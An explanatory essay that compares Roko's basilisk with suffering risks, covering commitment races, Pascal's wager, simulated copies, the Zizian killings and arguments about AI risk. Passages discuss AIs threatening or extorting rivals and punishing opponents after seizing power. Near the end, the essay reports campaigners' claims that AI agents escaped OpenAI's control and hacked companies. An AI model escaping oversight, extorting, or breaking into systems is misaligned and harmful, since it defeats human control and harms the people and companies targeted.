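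It is less clear whether the method would work between real AIs. Wei Dai said he had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory, and was not sure a good solution exists even in principle. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he did not know how to solve. His rule gives a sensible opponent no reason to make unfair demands, but an opponent may already have committed to ignoring such incentives. If that opponent demands $6, both sides still get nothing one time in six, and in a war between AIs the equivalent outcome could be a catastrophe.

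Later work has not settled the matter. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that being able to make binding commitments would help AIs trust each other, but could also make extortion easier by making their threats more credible. In April 2025, the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an AI could protect itself by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. The revised post claimed only that the method could keep a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

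The Center on Long-Term Risk warned of the same danger in an April 2026 research agenda, saying that AIs might use credible commitments to lock in incompatible demands. The agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, a class of arrangements that includes surrogate goals. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast surrogate goals with a commitment never to give in, because a surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off and so gives the threatener less reason to race to commit first. Surrogate goals wouldn't help anyone worried about the basilisk, though, since people can't simply choose to care about something new, let alone prove to a future AI that they do.

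No formal theory yet guarantees an outcome in which nobody gains by making threats, but nobody has proved that logical decision theories give in to blackmail either. It is therefore unclear how two AIs that could inspect each other's code would bargain. This uncertainty does much less to support the basilisk, because a person who has never seen the AI's code can ignore the threat.

### Rival AIs and Pascal's wager

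Pascal's wager faces the "many gods" objection. A person who worships one god to avoid hell might offend another god who sends the first god's worshippers there. A third god might reward honest doubt and punish people who believe out of self-interest. The wager gives no reason to worry about one of these gods more than the others.

One difficulty with the basilisk is that different future AIs might punish opposite choices. One might punish people who failed to help it, another might punish people who helped a competitor, and a third might punish anyone who gave in to blackmail, in order to discourage blackmailers. Yudkowsky suggested a milder response to blackmail in 2010, when he wrote that a friendly AI would probably take steps to cancel out whatever blackmailers gained from their victims.

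One objection is that the likelihood of the AI in Roko's story matters only in comparison with the likelihood of AIs that would punish the opposite behavior. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance of an AI that tortures people who did not donate, and the same chance of an equally cruel AI that tortures people who did. Donating then removes one danger and creates another of the same size. Making the torture a thousand times worse gives no reason to donate, because it makes both dangers a thousand times worse.

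A defender can reply that an AI that punishes people for not helping to create it is probably more likely than one that punishes people for helping. Almost any AI with long-term goals would benefit from having existed sooner, but it is harder to explain why an AI would punish people for helping. If the chances were 2 in a billion and 1 in a billion respectively, a large enough punishment would still be a reason to donate.

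If several groups are trying to build different AIs, it is less obvious that helping one is safer than not helping. Every donation to one project helps it compete with the others, so an AI willing to punish people for not helping might have just as much reason to punish those who helped a rival. A donor would also have to guess which AI will win. Nobody can show that these dangers cancel out exactly, but since nobody knows which is greater, the threat is not a clear reason either to donate or to refuse.

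*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* calls the thought experiment "a sort of a transhumanist Pascal's Wager" but notes that Pascal meant his wager for everyone, whereas the basilisk threatens only people who know about it and accept several unusual ideas. This difference makes the basilisk easier to escape, but it does not answer the objection about rival AIs.

The anthropologist Beth Singler examines the basilisk's resemblance to religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, one of the few academic articles on the subject. She discusses what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments and how people on the forum reacted to it. She argues that expecting the Singularity to be a being with its own aims can be an example of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns of thought or behaviour in a setting that regards itself as secular. This is striking because the communities she studies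 want to perfect human rationality and look down on religion.

Her interpretation helps explain why the story is so gripping. A powerful being that knows what you did, judges you after your death and punishes you for a lack of commitment is a familiar idea. An argument that resembles a religious one could still be sound, so the resemblance matters to the argument mainly because the many-gods objection works against both.

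### Whether a benevolent AI would torture anyone

Many people's first response to the basilisk is that an AI that tortures people isn't benevolent. Yudkowsky made this objection too, arguing that torture and blackmail conflict with ordinary human values. One commenter on *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* adds that people could agree to fund only AIs that refuse to torture.

The objection is that the AI's goal would prevent it from carrying out its threat. If the AI does what humanity would want on reflection, and humanity would not want it to torture donors for giving too little, then it won't. A benevolent AI would also count its victims' suffering as part of *c*, the cost of punishing them, so *c* could be enormous as well as *V*. If the torture lasted for ever, *c* might have no limit.

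One objection is that a truly friendly AI would never torture anyone. Roko anticipated some of this when he called the punishment unjust but utilitarian. Governments that claim to act for everyone's benefit still put people in prison to deter others. Roko was also arguing against building this kind of AI, so a critic who makes this objection partly agrees with him. They disagree only about whether coherent extrapolated volition would produce a truly friendly AI.

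If an AI that wanted only to make paperclips threatened to punish people who didn't help build it, they would have a strong reason never to build it. Such an AI would benefit from having existed sooner and would not care about its victims' suffering, but if everyone refuses to build it, it never exists and nobody is punished. The threat can only work on people who expect others to build the AI anyway, and even they might do better to try to stop the project than to join it.

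### Copies of the dead

Roko's AI could punish people who died before it existed only by creating copies of them, and many critics don't see why they should care what happens to a copy. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* rejects the idea that a copy of you would be you, and questions whether you are the same person as your future self. The post argues that looking after your future self is at least psychologically necessary, whereas being selfish on behalf of a copy is baffling. One commenter quotes Adam Smith's remark that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would not sleep tonight, but would snore through the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen.

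This objection challenges the premise that the AI can punish the people who failed to help it. It is weak on its own, because many readers could still be alive when the AI arrives. Another commenter suggests that the AI would do better to threaten their family and friends, which would not require a theory of personal identity.

Another, more unsettling reply is that you might already be the copy. Suppose the AI runs 99 simulations of your life up to the moment when you decide whether to help. You couldn't tell these lives from the original, so you might conclude there is a 99% chance you are in a simulation and about to be punished. Because you and your copies reason in the same way, they make the same decision you do.

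The idea that you might be a simulated copy makes the threat more personal but no more credible. You would have reason to think you were probably a copy only if you already had good reason to believe the AI would run the simulations, and nobody can predict that. Running them would also increase the resources needed to punish people.

A commenter called Owlmirror raises a better objection. To punish someone who has died, the AI must be able to recreate them accurately. If it can do that, it can presumably recreate everyone else who died before it existed and give them happy lives. But the AI was supposed to be in a hurry because people it could have saved die every day. If it can bring them back, arriving late does much less harm. If it can't, it can't bring back the people it wants to punish either, and would be torturing other people instead.

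Owlmirror notes that the AI might be able to make accurate copies only of people who are still alive or whose brains have been preserved, and could then punish those people. This would restore the AI's reason to hurry, but it would also mean that the AI could not punish most people who died before it arrived.

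## Why the two ideas are confused and what separates them

A claim that an AI might torture vast numbers of simulated minds could refer to either idea. Daniel introduced suffering risks in 2017 with the story of Greta, the upload who spends months in solitary confinement because she won't obey. In July 2026, the Croatian news site 24sata retold the basilisk in *FOTO Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, where the victims suffer endless torture in a simulation they can't tell from real life. In both stories, a machine controls everything its victim experiences, and the people who tell them soon cite numbers too large to picture.

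Many of the same people discuss both ideas. LessWrong hosted Roko's post and has wiki entries on both. Oesterheld has written about cooperating with civilisations too distant to contact, which relies on the same kind of reasoning as the basilisk, and has also worked on surrogate goals, which could reduce suffering risks.

The basilisk is far more famous than suffering risks. In 2018, The Conversation reported that the basilisk had brought together Elon Musk and the musician Grimes. Musk had thought of a pun on "Rococo" and "Roko", and found that Grimes had already used it for a character in a 2015 music video. Work on suffering risks has never had this kind of publicity, so the basilisk is probably the only thing many people can compare it with.

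### A point-by-point comparison

| | Suffering risks | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A class of possible outcomes with many possible causes | One argument about what one hypothetical AI would do |
| Who would suffer | Mostly beings that do not exist yet, such as digital minds or animals on other planets | People who foresaw the AI and did not help, or copies of them |
| Why the AI would cause it | Usually as a side effect of another goal, sometimes to carry out a threat or from malice | To punish people, because the prospect of punishment was supposed to make them help |
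| Unusual decision theory | Not needed | Essential |
| Whether hearing the idea puts you in danger | No | Supposedly yes |
| What to do about it | Make such futures less likely, for example by preventing conflict between AIs | In the popular version, help to build the AI; in Roko's own, don't build an AI with this goal |
| What would refute it | Showing that every important route is impossible or negligible | Showing that one premise is false |

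The case against Roko's basilisk does little to settle whether advanced AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale. Roko's argument fails if nobody alive today can predict what a future AI would do to them. Even then, a company could run a billion digital workers without noticing that they suffer, and settlers could spread wild animal suffering by taking animals to other planets.

The two ideas also appeal to different concerns. The basilisk is frightening because the victim might be you. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* mocks this fear by asking whether you would be terrified to learn that someone might build a simulation and torture a character based on you. The post says it shouldn't matter much that the character has your name, but grants that it is potentially unsettling to think simulated characters might be sentient. People who work on suffering risks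 would agree on both points. They worry about the characters' suffering, whether or not any of them is a copy of someone now alive.

According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Roko's basilisk*, merely hearing the argument was supposed to put a person at risk of torture. Learning about suffering risks has no such effect, and someone who knows that digital workers might suffer is more likely to notice if they do. Some research on suffering risks could still be hazardous, such as a detailed study of which threats work best, which might help an extortionist. But the extortionist's use of the study would endanger people who had never read it just as much as people who had.

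### Whether the basilisk would be a suffering risk

Suppose that all the objections to Roko's argument fail and the AI punishes a million people for 1,000 subjective years each. The total is

10^6 people × 10^3 years = 10^9 person-years

About 8 billion people are alive, so humanity lives through about 8 billion person-years every year. The punishment would total as many person-years as humanity lives through in six and a half weeks. That would be an atrocity, but Daniel's definition of a suffering risk requires much more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

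Suppose that 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 20 years because so many died as small children, and that they spent 1% of that time in severe suffering. That gives a rough total of 2 × 10^10 person-years of severe human suffering so far. The table below compares several versions of the punishment with this figure, which excludes animals. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Version of the punishment | Person-years | Compared with severe human suffering so far |
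|---|---|---|
| 5,000 donors, 1,000 years each | 5 × 10^6 | 1/4,000 |
| A million people, 1,000 years each | 10^9 | 1/20 |
| A million people, a billion years each | 10^15 | 50,000 times |
| Ten million copies of each of a million people, 1,000 years each | 10^16 | 500,000 times |

Every year of severe suffering counts equally in the table. If a year of the AI's torture were a thousand times worse than a year of the severe suffering people have experienced, the second version would come to 50 times the historical total.

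The basilisk could therefore be a suffering risk if the punishment were extreme enough, or if the AI made enough copies. Some popular versions are that extreme. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes the software commentator Carl Brown, who takes his account from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. In that account, the AI tortures a copy of your mind for "billions of subjective years".

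Longer punishments make the story more frightening but weaken the argument. Anyone who would ignore a thousand years of torture would probably ignore a billion, so the extra years would gain the AI almost nothing and use more of its resources.

The relative definition gives similar results. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that 10^19 minds will each suffer for a year, expected future suffering from that source alone is 10^13 person-years. A punishment of 10^9 person-years would be 0.01% of that total, while one of 10^15 person-years would be 100 times the total.

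Even the largest version of Roko's basilisk would be only one of many possible suffering risks, and much less likely than most. Ruling it out would barely reduce the reasons to worry about the others.

### Threats between powerful agents

The two ideas share one possibility, that an AI might cause suffering to carry out a threat. Conflict between powerful agents is among the more serious ways a suffering risk could arise. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel pointed out that agents competing for resources may cause suffering even if all of them dislike it. He cited most wars as evidence that this does not require sadism or hatred.

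Such threats don't require influence on the past. Suppose an AI wants resources from ten rivals and threatens them one at a time. The first refuses. Carrying out the threat would use 5 units of the AI's resources, but if seeing this persuades even one of the other nine to hand over 100 units, the AI gains at least 95 units overall. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore have a reason to carry out the threat. Roko's AI has no such reason, because once it exists, it no longer needs to persuade anyone to create it.

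The Conversation's version of the basilisk blurs this difference. In it, the AI tortures people who opposed or resisted its creation because this helps to deter insurrection. Human dictators punish old enemies for the same reason, and an AI that had seized power might too. But it would punish its active opponents, because punishing someone who read a forum post in 2010 and did nothing about it would not deter people who could still rebel.

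The objections to the basilisk are much weaker against threats between AIs, which might be able to inspect each other's code and might not be able to ignore each other safely. People can therefore reject all of Roko's premises and still think research on AI conflict is important.

### Whether suffering risks are Pascal's wager again

The basilisk is often compared to Pascal's wager, and it is easy to make the same complaint about suffering risks. People who worry about these risks also seem to describe a hell, admit that it may be unlikely, and argue that it is bad enough that we should work to avoid it anyway.

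Daniel expected this complaint. He told his audience that the one thing to remember about the probability of suffering risks was "This is not Pascal's wager!" Pascal's hell comes from what Daniel called "one arbitrarily selected ancient collection of books", and nobody can show that it is more likely than any competing hell. He argued that worries about suffering risks come from scientific theories and general knowledge of how the world works, and noted that researchers had even published a roadmap for copying human brains, with concrete milestones.

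The available evidence is a good answer to the charge that worrying about suffering risks is arbitrary. People know something about how firms treat workers who can't complain and how wars start, and they can learn more about whether machines could suffer. In Pascal's wager, no comparable research could help someone choose which god to worship.

There is much less evidence for the later steps in the scenarios. An engineer who has never seen a bridge fail can estimate its chance of failing from the strength of steel and the history of other bridges, but there are no other civilisations with superintelligence to learn from. Daniel claimed only that reasoning from the evidence "could in principle" justify the conclusion that the probability is not negligible.

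He also warned against dismissing suffering risks because they sound absurd. Psychologists have found that people judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, so they may underestimate things that have never happened. This is a reason to distrust a feeling of absurdity, but it doesn't show that the probability is high. The same bias could also make people overestimate the risk, since anyone who has watched Greta's story on television can easily recall a tormented upload.

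Suppose a research programme could reduce the probability of a future with 10^19 victims by a tenth. If that future has a 1% chance of happening, the programme has one chance in a thousand of preventing it. People routinely pay to protect themselves against dangers of that size. If the future has only one chance in a trillion, the programme has one chance in ten trillion of making a difference. Yet the expected benefit is still

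10^19 victims × 10^−13 = 10^6 victims

By this calculation, the programme, which will almost certainly achieve nothing, is as good as one that is certain to spare a million people. Here the reasoning does resemble Pascal's, because the conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the hell and would hold even if the evidence about technology were nearly worthless.

One reply is that most individual efforts have a tiny chance of mattering. A single vote might have one chance in ten million of deciding a national election, yet people don't usually call voting a Pascal's wager. Together, though, the voters are certain to decide it. A fair test for suffering risks is whether everyone working on them together would have a reasonable chance of preventing one. They might if the total probability is 1%, but not if it is one in a trillion. Nobody has reliable enough estimates to rule out either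 figure.

Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. This avoids Pascal's conclusion, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the danger into scenarios. If a 1% risk is split into a hundred thousand equally likely scenarios, each has a one in ten million chance, so someone who applied the cut-off to each would ignore a danger that deserves attention. It makes more sense to apply the cut-off to the total probability, but nobody knows what that is.

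Very small probabilities also bring back something like the many-gods objection. Alignment research could prevent some suffering risks but make near misses more likely. If it removes a tenth of a 1% risk, small errors in estimating its side effects won't matter. But nobody can tell whether it helps if it lowers the risk by three in a trillion in one way and raises it by somewhere between two and four in a trillion in another. Daniel's reply compares the probabilities of different hells, but supporters of a particular project also have to show that it makes hell less likely overall.

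### Harms that journalists have linked to the basilisk

The earliest reported harm is distress among LessWrong users. *Slate* reported in 2014 that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had brought several users "to the point of breakdown". Brown quotes this sentence, which may be the source of the claim that some of them had nervous breakdowns.

More recent coverage has linked the basilisk to several killings. The Zizians are a small group that broke away from the rationalist community, the network of people around LessWrong, and followed a blogger known as Ziz LaSota. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in May that police blamed members of the group for crimes from California to Vermont.

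In *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, an article for *The Nation*, Byron (2025) describes six deaths. In November 2022, the group's landlord, Curtis Lind, survived a stabbing and shot two members, one of whom died. A few months later, police found the parents of another member dead from gunshot wounds. In January 2025, Lind was stabbed to death shortly before he was due to testify about the earlier attack. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont. When the article appeared in March, three members were awaiting trial in connection with the attacks on Lind, and most of the accusations against the group were still unproven.

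Byron connects the violence to the basilisk by describing the Zizians as misfits who believed that only they could save the world from it. But the triggers she reports were more ordinary: a dispute over rent, a witness who was about to testify and a traffic stop by the Border Patrol. She gives no motive for the deaths of the parents. The group also had many other unusual beliefs. LaSota preached strict veganism, taught that the two halves of a person's brain can differ in morality and gender, and defended violence for the greater good.

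Byron adds that LaSota claimed credit for the suicides of two followers, and suggests that fear of the basilisk could explain them. She doesn't quote either follower about the basilisk. Her article is good evidence that the basilisk was part of the group's thinking, but not that it caused any of the deaths.

Some headlines went much further. In early 2025 the technology site Futurism, which collects its coverage on a page called *Roko's basilisk*, referred to a "Roko's Basilisk Murder Cult". Longreads' *The Delirious, Violent, Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) reproduces a passage by Evan Ratliff, who spent years following the group for *Wired*, that uses the word as a metaphor. Ratliff wrote that the story itself had begun to seem like a basilisk, because it trapped anyone who examined it in its world.

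### The basilisk in arguments about AI risk

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

Albert Burneko's Defector essay *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) appeared the next day and began with the popular version of the basilisk. Burneko calls Anthropic's warnings "laughable on their face" when applied to today's AI, which he compares to autocorrect. Brown's criticism reappeared in July 2026 in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*. Brown claims that the original basilisk discussions show "what kind of crazy underlies all this SuperAI nonsense".

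Brown's inference is historically mistaken. Bostrom published his example of a superintelligence that kills people while solving a mathematical problem in 2002, eight years before Roko's post. That example does not require acausal threats, copies of the dead or an AI that cares who helped to create it. The strength of the argument that a misaligned AI might kill everyone does not depend on the basilisk.

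Brown acknowledges that some people who worry about AI reject every version of the basilisk. He replies that the story still shows how much power they think a superintelligence would have. This would be a fair criticism of an argument that requires an AI to bring back the dead. But an AI would need far less power to kill living people or to run programs that suffer.

Burneko's comparison with autocorrect is a claim about what AI can do, so it should be judged on evidence about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an update published a year after the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents got out of OpenAI's control in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. They are campaigners with a case to make, and the incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone. But the incidents are evidence against the comparison, since autocorrect has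 never broken into a company.

Burneko has a better point about inevitability. He argues that AI companies want the public to stop asking whether to build dangerous AI and ask only how. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, because people who accept it obey a future they could refuse. The comparison fits the popular version, but Roko himself concluded that people should not build the AI he described, which is the kind of decision Burneko wants humanity to be able to make.

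Roko's more recent views make him an even odder representative of AI doom. In February 2026, he joined a livestream hosted by Liron Shapira, who runs a show about the dangers of AI and had recently revised his beliefs about them. Shapira (2026) writes in the show notes for *Q&A* that Roko thought these revisions didn't go nearly far enough. The list of topics includes a surprise guest, apparently Roko, who says that alignment isn't a problem.

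A milder argument concerns how far to trust the people giving the warnings. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, argues that the public needs to understand the rationalist community before deciding how seriously to take Coxon. He describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people, including employees of AI organisations, sang and listened to readings about the possible end of humanity. He also mentions the Zizians and workshops that former participants called coercive. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a member of the community counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless.

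This history matters when someone asks to be believed on their own authority. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a personal judgement, and people who can't check his reasons may reasonably ask whether his community tends to exaggerate dangers. The history matters much less for claims that outsiders can check, such as whether an AI agent broke into a company's computers. The basilisk is also weak evidence about the community's judgement, because most of the LessWrong users who replied to Roko rejected his argument.

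Association with the basilisk may harm work on suffering risks more than it harms warnings about extinction, because suffering risks look more like the basilisk and fewer people have heard the case for them. Daniel worried in 2017 that talk of cosmic suffering might be too weird to attract funding. He took comfort from the history of AI safety, since people had mocked worries about superintelligence ten years earlier as being about *The Terminator*, but by 2017 Bill Gates had endorsed a book on the subject. A strange idea can become respectable, although many ideas that sounded ridiculous at first have turned out to be wrong.
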